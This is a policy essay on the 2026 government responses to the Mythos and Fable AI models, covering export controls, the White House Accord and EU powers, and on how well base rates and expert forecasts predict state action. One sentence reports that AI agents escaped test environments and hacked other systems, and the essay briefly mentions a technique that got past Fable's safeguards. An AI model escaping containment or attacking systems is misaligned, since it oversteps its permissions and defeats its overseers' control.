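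The main question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A deemed export occurs only when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person. A Fable user types a request and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover such access.

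The government could reply that foreigners can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, so selling them access may give away the technology itself. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of ordinary software, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly exempts that version. Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers from a model might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon, but the letter restricted the models as a whole rather than particular answers.

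In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of advanced models on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May. When officials wanted to restrict Fable a year later, they had to stretch other, less clear provisions to cover it.

### Eighteen days

An Anthropic customer brought the first legal challenge. Legion LegalTech, a small San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Legion told the court that the harm from losing access was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026).

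The government began to relax the order three days later. On 26 June it allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. The original order had barred them, including some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

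On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls completely, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on procedures for these models and future ones (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

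Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work with the official testers, and computing power for their tests. Many of these promises extended work it was already doing.

Legion dropped its suit once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms. No court therefore decided whether the order was legal. The government can try the same method again, and the next company to receive such a letter won't know whether it could win in court.

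This power may have affected other companies even though the government sent no further letter. In late June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, although Sam Altman said the process was not "optimal". So soon after the order, OpenAI would have found the request hard to refuse.

Anthropic had a financial reason to settle. It was preparing to sell shares to the public after investors had valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the threat of another shutdown could have hurt that sale. A high valuation makes outright nationalization expensive, but it may also make a company more willing to accept the government's conditions.

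### How outsiders judged the order

William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that the order raises a familiar problem. Weak controls let rivals obtain dangerous technology, he writes, while strict ones reduce American companies' sales and encourage other countries to develop alternatives. His examples are encryption, night vision equipment and communications satellites. The order's eighteen days were too short for anyone to build a rival to Fable, so it does not test his argument directly. But buyers may also respond to the risk of another order.

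Reinsch doubted that any technical fix would last, but he correctly predicted that better safeguards and more testing would probably settle the dispute. Rozenshtein noted early that both sides wanted a quick solution. They got this right by reasoning about what the government and the company wanted, without counting past cases.

Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the episode showed that American AI law is inadequate, because officials had to improvise with export controls and supply-chain rules. He also considers it settled that the government, not the companies, will decide which models are too dangerous. That seems premature, because the government withdrew the order after Anthropic made changes and had not established its authority in court. Anthropic also says the government's own testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong.

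Froman is more convincing when he warns that the order may push foreign businesses towards weaker alternatives, many of them Chinese. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. Their response fits the view that states react mainly to each other, though Europe and South Korea had started their own programmes before June 2026.

Hoefer asks what standard the government was applying. Officials could restrict a model only if it adds something dangerous to what people can already get elsewhere, or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if others have it too. Anthropic's defence relies on the first standard. The second would allow far more restrictions, and it is easier to apply because officials don't have to know what every other model can do. Hoefer also gives a serious justification for the second, which is that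 nobody can take a capability back once it has spread.

A forecaster who expected officials to use the broader standard would predict many more such orders, but the public record does not show them so far. By October, Anthropic was offering newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, to qualified security professionals. However, VandeHei reports that the administration has privately rejected or held back several models, which suggests that the published orders are an undercount.

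### The White House Accord and the EU's new powers

On 29 September 2026, 175 days after the announcement of Mythos, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

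These deadlines make the Accord easier to check than most voluntary pledges. Even if all six companies meet them, the Accord will still count as inaction. It would become a step towards control without ownership if the government made the audits a condition for federal contracts or for releasing a model.

On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This was 117 days after Mythos was announced, but the timing was a coincidence because the EU had set the date in 2024.

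The Commission may soon use these powers. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't apply to such testing because it exempts research.

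The Commission could first enforce its rules for general-purpose models 44 months after ChatGPT's release. That was very late for ChatGPT, but it meant the Commission had a power it could use when later models caused trouble. A law that comes too late for one leap can still apply to the next if it is broad enough and is not repealed. The American reporting rule of 2023 did not last long enough to help with Mythos.

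### Scoring the reactions

The table shows the main public reactions to Mythos and its successors in 2026. It lists voluntary measures as inaction even where they fit another view better.

| Date | Act | Days since 7 April | Type of response | View it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | US officials meet bank chiefs | 0 | Inaction | Little or late action |
| 10 April | Bank of Canada meets banks | 3 | Inaction | Little or late action |
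| 22 April | British authorities meet financial firms | 15 | Inaction | Little or late action |
| 5 May | Three companies agree to US testing | 28 | Inaction | Step-by-step control |
| 2 June | Trump orders a voluntary framework | 56 | Inaction towards developers | Step-by-step control |
| 12 June | US restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 66 | Secrecy, through an emergency export rule | Secrecy, or emergency rules after a near miss |
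| 30 June | US lifts the order in return for promises | 84 | Reversal | Step-by-step control |
| 2 August | EU enforcement powers begin | 117 | Rules, scheduled in 2024 | Little or late action |
| 29 September | Companies sign White House Accord | 175 | Inaction | Step-by-step control |

The 66 days run from the first announcement of Mythos to the first binding order against a developer. That order came only three days after the release of the two models it restricted. If the executive order of 2 June is counted because it bound federal agencies, the delay from the Mythos announcement is 56 days.

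Even 66 days is fast by historical standards. Among the nine earlier peacetime cases without visible harm, only the American ban on funding for human cloning came sooner. Adding the June order as a tenth case raises the share of governments that acted within 180 days from two in nine to three in ten, and raises the share that turned to secrecy by the same amount.

The view that states will do little still fits most of the rows, and it fits Canada and Britain better than the United States. But a forecast that no binding measure would reach an American developer within 180 days would have been wrong. The record is mixed for the view that governments gain control step by step. Officials gained earlier access to new models and more influence over their release, but both depended on promises that the companies could break. By the end of June, the one binding restriction officials had imposed was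 no longer in force.

No government took over a company. Mythos was arguably the closest event so far to the frightening demonstration that Aschenbrenner expected to set off a national project. His deadline has not passed, but the first eight months brought nothing like the merger or the spending he predicted. *AI 2027* was more accurate in its early part, where officials respond to a model's hacking skills by asking for more security.

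In several reactions to AI since 2023, an agency used an existing power to restrict a system, the company changed something, and the agency lifted the restriction. None of the six views predicts this sequence very precisely. It took about four weeks with ChatGPT in Italy, ten weeks with DeepSeek in South Korea and eighteen days with Fable in the United States. The sequence depends on the company cooperating. When the Italian authority questioned DeepSeek in 2025, the company replied that European law did not apply to it, and no quick settlement followed.

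The American acts of 2026 are not independent cases, because the same president and many of the same officials were responsible for all of them, and each act affected the next. Anthropic's promises in June, for instance, built on the executive order that Trump had signed four weeks earlier. Counting the 2025 letter to Nvidia as secrecy too would raise the share for secrecy to four in eleven, or 36%. But the same department, under the same secretary, sent both letters, so the second is weak evidence of what another administration would do.

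If Canada and Britain get their own rows as cases of inaction after Mythos, and the Nvidia letter is still left out, the shares change again. Secrecy falls to three of twelve cases (25%) and inaction rises to four (33%). The Canadian and British cases are not fully independent either, because officials in both countries were responding to the same company's announcement and knew that Washington was already dealing with it.

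## How well past cases predict government action

A base rate helps a forecaster only if governments tend to do what other governments did in similar situations. Nobody can test this properly on leaps in AI yet, because there have been too few of them. But researchers have tested how well people predict decisions in disputes, and whether thinking about past cases improves their predictions.

### Experiments on real conflicts

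In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) described eight real conflicts to people and asked them what the parties had decided. The conflicts included a nurses' strike over pay, a hostile takeover bid and a confrontation between nations preparing for war. Green and Armstrong chose obscure conflicts or disguised them so that participants wouldn't recognize them. Participants chose from three to six possible decisions for each conflict, and random guesses would have been right 28% of the time.

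Students' forecasts about how conflicts would end were right 29% of the time and experts' 32%. Experts with less than five years of experience did slightly better than the rest. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that the experts' confident forecasts were right 28% of the time and their unconfident ones 41%. Accuracy depended much more on the conflict than on the forecaster's expertise, experience or confidence. Eleven of fifteen experts correctly predicted how the nurses' strike ended, but none of eight got the takeover bid right.

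Green and Armstrong think experts rarely get the chance to learn from their forecasts, because each conflict looks new, many last so long that the expert has moved on before they end, and the parties may change course in response to a prediction. The same problems apply to people who forecast AI policy.

The same study also tested a method close to using base rates. Some students imagined 100 situations like the one described and said how many would end in each decision, while others picked the most likely decision. Both groups were right 33% of the time. But the students had to make up their frequencies, so the experiment is weak evidence about forecasters who can count real past cases.

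A stricter method worked better. In Green and Armstrong's *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), each expert listed past conflicts that resembled the new one, rated how similar they were, and matched each outcome to one of the possible decisions. Someone else then took the outcome of the expert's top-rated case as the forecast. An expert on export controls might rate encryption software 8 out of 10 for similarity to a powerful AI model and the atomic bomb 5. The forecast would then be that the government will require an export licence, as it did for encryption software, even if the expert expected it to do nothing.

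Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also tested simulated interaction, in which people role-play the parties to a dispute and the decision they reach is used as the forecast.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Picking at random | 28% |
| Students using their own judgement | 29% |
| Experts using their own judgement | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| The same, for experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |
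| Simulated interaction | 62% |

These results support the careful use of past cases, but the 60% figure is probably too high for AI. The experts who could think of two good analogies may have been better forecasters anyway, or may have had easier conflicts to predict. Hardly anyone has direct experience of a government reacting to a sudden leap in a privately owned technology. The participants also chose from a short list that included the right answer. Before June 2026, few forecasters would have thought to list an order that barred only foreigners from a commercial AI model.

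### What Tetlock found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost 20 years. According to Collins in *Expert Political Judgment*, a typical question offered three outcomes, such as whether a government would keep, lose or strengthen its position at the next election, and the experts rated how likely each was. People often summarize the results by saying the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

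*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects that summary. It does confirm that experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and had trouble beating simple base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. This is the best evidence for base rates, because policy changes are close to what AI forecasters want to predict. But forecasters of elections or interest rates have a longer record to extrapolate from than AI forecasters do.

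Tetlock and colleagues also scored much longer forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 they asked people which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 also which borders would change. By 2022 all the answers were known. When specialists on nuclear proliferation thought a country more likely than not to get nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for other forecasters. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes.

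One explanation, from the commentary *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, is that proliferation is a technical subject. If so, specialists might be most useful for the technical parts of an AI forecast, such as which powers an agency could use without going to Congress.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study had serious limits. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They could give probabilities only in steps of 10 points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers also asked about things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Their follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, suggests that most questions were easier than those in other forecasting tournaments or that the participants were unusually gifted, and that probably both are partly true.

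A government's reaction to a sudden leap in AI capability is among the least slow-moving variables in politics. Tetlock and colleagues also point out that if the best forecasters had been more dismissive of the risk of a catastrophe than everyone else, its unexpected arrival would damage their scores the most.

### The reference class problem

Four of the twenty historical cases were takeovers, all of them in wartime. The next leap in AI may well come in peacetime, in which case the estimated chance of a takeover is 20% based on all twenty cases but zero based only on the peacetime ones.

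Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class. The problem arises when probability is defined as a frequency, but Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the other main accounts also face it, including the one that treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. A forecaster who calls the 20% a personal judgement therefore still needs a reason for relying on one class over another.

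A forecaster who uses the narrowest class of past cases that fits will soon run out of cases. Suppose they describe each case by five yes-or-no features, such as whether there was a war and whether a private company owned the technology. Five features produce 32 combinations. With twenty cases, at least twelve combinations are empty, and most of the others probably contain only one or two cases. If the forecaster keeps adding features, eventually no past case will match the one they are trying to predict.

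More data would help up to a point. A car insurer with millions of customers can check whether drivers' ages or the colours of their cars improve its predictions for new customers, but it still has to assume that next year's drivers will behave like last year's. People disagree about whether AI companies will resemble earlier inventors, and collecting more cases of earlier inventors can't settle that disagreement.

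Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional on something, which makes 20% and zero correct answers to different questions. He accepts that this doesn't tell anyone which answer to rely on. An honest forecaster would publish the rates for several reference classes and explain the choice between them.

### The analogies officials use

Officials also reason from past cases. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used interviews and declassified documents to study why the United States went to war in Vietnam in 1965. Khong found that three precedents could account for the decisions: the Korean War, the Munich agreement of 1938, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Leaders used them to work out what was at stake and what might go wrong, not only to justify decisions they had already made.

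The Korean War was the past case that mattered most. It suggested that American troops could stop a communist attack from the north, but also that China might join the war if they went too far. This helps explain why President Johnson sent troops and increased the bombing gradually, without invading North Vietnam. George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned that the United States could be defeated in Vietnam as the French had been, but he failed to persuade the administration.

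Khong also explains that policymakers often use analogies badly because they tend to pick a vivid case that looks similar on the surface and overlook the differences. Forecasters do the same, usually with the Manhattan Project. But a bad analogy can still be useful evidence if officials believe it. Hatz notes that policymakers already compare AI with nuclear weapons, and a forecaster who expects them to continue should assign a higher probability to secrecy.

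The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that people who use historical analogies usually have a conclusion in mind already. This is less of a problem for forecasting, because if officials keep bringing up the Manhattan Project, the analogy is either shaping their plans or revealing them.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a simple check that the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May designed for officials. Whenever someone mentions a precedent, the group lists how it resembles the present and how it differs. May advised more discussion if they had listed fewer than three similarities or three differences. For the atomic bomb, the similarities to frontier AI would include its military value, its huge cost and the fear of a rival. The bomb was built during a world war, and most of the other differences concern ownership, because no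 private business was making atomic bombs for the government to take over.

Forecasts can also influence officials. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* warns that confident claims about a coming American project could lead other countries to start their own, which would make an American project more likely.

### Scoring the forecasts

Several people made dated or at least checkable forecasts about AI before the events of 2026. Some of the clearest come from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a website where users estimate the chances of political events. Its users gave a 1% chance that the US would pass a law substantively regulating AI systems or their development before 2026. Their consensus estimate of the chance that the US would introduce or expand export controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights in 2025 fell from 56% at the end of July to 10% in early December.

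| Forecast | Made in | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 | 2024 | Not yet due |
| Cheng and Katzke: a single government-led project is unlikely | 2024 | Correct so far, but no deadline |
| Cheng and Katzke: government control will keep growing as AI advances | 2024 | Too vague to score |
| *AI 2027*: China begins to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026 | 2025 | Apparently wrong |
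| *AI 2027*: Washington tightens security through the leading company's contract in early 2027 | 2025 | Not yet due |
| IAPS workshop: 3% chance that the government compels a company to build the first AIR-10 | 2025 | Not yet due (2035) |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: 1% chance of a US law regulating AI before 2026 | 2025 | No such law passed |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: 10% chance of new AI export controls in 2025 | 2025 | Depends on the wording |
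| Metaculus: 20% chance that the US government takes control of an AI company before 2029 | 2025 | Not yet due |

People can disagree about how even the short-range questions resolved. In April 2025 Congress passed a law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including those made with AI. It regulates what people do with AI more than the systems themselves, so the 1% still looks right. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended many of its export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms, then suspended the change in November. A scorer could count that as an expansion of controls on AI chips, or ignore it because it covered many other goods and didn't last.

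Open Philanthropy, a research funder, found that older long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to check. Forecasts of government action on AI can have the same problem. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke predicted that government involvement in AI "will only escalate" as the technology advances. Read literally, this was wrong in January 2025, when President Trump cancelled the reporting rule for developers. They could reply that they meant the long-run trend, but they set no date for checking it. Aschenbrenner gave a date, but he predicted "some form of" government project, and a generous scorer might count a slightly stronger version of the White House's secret framework for reviewing models.

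*AI 2027* is easier to check because it is a story with dates. In the story, the Chinese government starts pooling the country's AI research in mid-2026, and the best researchers are due to merge into one group within about a year. There is no public sign of this. In September 2026, when US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were still separate. But a story with many steps will almost always get some wrong. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, all ten will happen only about 11% of the time.

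A 2023 workshop by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, produced a similar story as background for one of its four scenarios. In it, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, which was nearly right, as the company released it that August. Terrorists then use a similar model to blackmail politicians in 2026, the scandal leads to an international pause, and China is at least five years behind. No such attack or pause had happened by December 2026, and one estimate put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The story was much more accurate about the date of the technology than about the politics, but one story is weak evidence that technology is easier to predict.

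The IAPS workshop's 3% forecast for legal compulsion runs to 2035, but some of the reasons behind it can already be checked. Three participants thought the political climate was against compulsion and unlikely to change. Yet within a year, the Secretary of War had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and the Commerce Department had ordered the company to cut off foreign users. Both disputes were about how people could use existing models, so neither counts against the 3% itself. Two participants said that nobody needed to compel companies to build AIR-10 because they were already trying to, and that reason has held up. Participants also suggested that companies might work with the government voluntarily for fear of harsher measures later, which fits OpenAI's decision to restrict GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

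### One forecast scored

The Brier score measures how far a forecast probability was from what happened. It is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event occurs.

Suppose that on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a forecaster estimated the chance that the US would impose a binding measure against an AI developer within 180 days. Governments had acted that quickly in two of nine earlier peacetime cases without visible harm, so the forecaster said 22%. The US issued a binding order on day 66. The forecast's Brier score is (0.22 − 1)², or about 0.61, which is much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received.

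A 22% forecast can be good even if the event happens. If events like this happen 22% of the time, a forecaster who always says 22% will have an average Brier score of about 0.17 over many questions, which is better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. One result can't show whether a forecaster was unlucky or used the wrong reference class, and too few questions about state reactions to AI have resolved so far to tell.

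### Games, workshops and early signs

Simulated interaction did best in Green's thesis, which is a reason to try forecasting state reactions with war games. In the best-known AI game, Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and companies while AI advances over several imaginary years. In 2024, its facilitators published an account of 43 games. They describe recurring patterns, such as races that make everyone less safe, based on their experience of running the games. RAND has run exercises in which participants act as senior US officials during an AI crisis. Estimating how often players choose state control would require running many games from the same starting point and counting the results.

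The rate at which governments act in these games would probably be too high as a forecast. Players have set aside a day to deal with AI, while real officials also have wars and budgets to think about. The organizers tell players that the leap has happened and ask them each round what they will do. Players also don't face shareholder lawsuits, judges who can suspend their orders, or elections. Because these conditions encourage action, inaction in a game is stronger evidence than action, and players representing governments did very little in some of the AI Futures Project's games. Green's role-players also had an advantage over players in AI games, because they acted out disputes with known parties and a short list of possible endings. The designers of an AI game have to invent the situation, and their own theory of what governments do may shape the result.

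Expert workshops are cheaper and produce probabilities. According to the IAPS study, the IDEA method it used is too new for anyone to know its long-run accuracy, and skilled forecasters have beaten subject experts over periods of about a year. Discussion in the study's workshop barely changed anyone's mind, and Green and Armstrong found that working together didn't improve experts' structured analogies. The main benefit of a workshop may be its list of reasons, which others can check as events unfold.

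A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens first. The Metaculus workshop estimated a 51% or 68% chance, depending on hardware policy, that more than ten organizations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. Only five or six people, on average, answered each question, so the estimates are weak. But the method is well suited to forecasting state reactions, because officials usually give signs before they act.

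The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) recommends that the government choose such signs in advance. It reports on a forum of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025, where participants preferred practical thresholds to exam-like benchmarks. Their examples included AI systems that automate much of research or work alone for long periods. Forecasters could add political signs:

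- Officials ask a developer to withdraw a model, and it refuses.
- An agency uses an old power on AI for the first time.
- A developer reports a serious failure of its safeguards.
- Officials begin to describe a model as a weapon.

According to David Sacks, officials had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable before the June order, and it had refused. Someone who knew this could have put the chance of a binding order within two weeks far above 22%, but outsiders learned of the refusal only afterwards. The main weakness of this approach is that the most useful signs are often private. Another is that nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never occurs.

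### What base rates are good for

Base rates are most useful for checking overconfident forecasts. None of the thirteen peacetime cases included a government takeover, which counts against the view that one is nearly certain after the next leap. Governments eventually acted in seven of the nine cases without visible harm, which also counts against being sure that they will do nothing.

Past cases are less useful for ranking the possible responses. They suggest that government takeover is the least likely response in peacetime, which fits the events of 2026. But after a leap without visible harm, a forecaster needs other ways to judge which is most likely among state programmes, secrecy, rules and inaction.

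Base rates predicted timing badly. The median delay in past cases without visible harm was 17 months, but the first binding order after Mythos took 66 days. Base rates also could not have predicted that Anthropic would be the target, because lists of past cases record technologies and leave out disputes between a company and the government. Someone reading the news in May 2026 would have guessed Anthropic at once. A list of cases could not have predicted the legal tool either. The Commerce Department had used similar letters to restrict chip sales, so its recent practice was a better guide than older cases such as the atomic bomb.

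Better data could fix some of this. A forecaster needs about 60 independent cases to estimate a rate of about 20% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. With nine cases, the margin is about 26 points. The extra cases would have to come largely from outside the United States and from technologies that private companies developed first.

How researchers choose the cases matters as much as how many they choose. They should start with a list of technological surprises, perhaps from old newspapers or intelligence reports, and only then find out what each government did. Otherwise they will again miss the cases where governments did nothing. For each case they should record the dates of the first private request and the first binding order, the legal power the government used, and when it dropped the measure. A database of binding orders alone would omit the 2026 pause in AI research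 on encryption, which officials achieved solely through requests.
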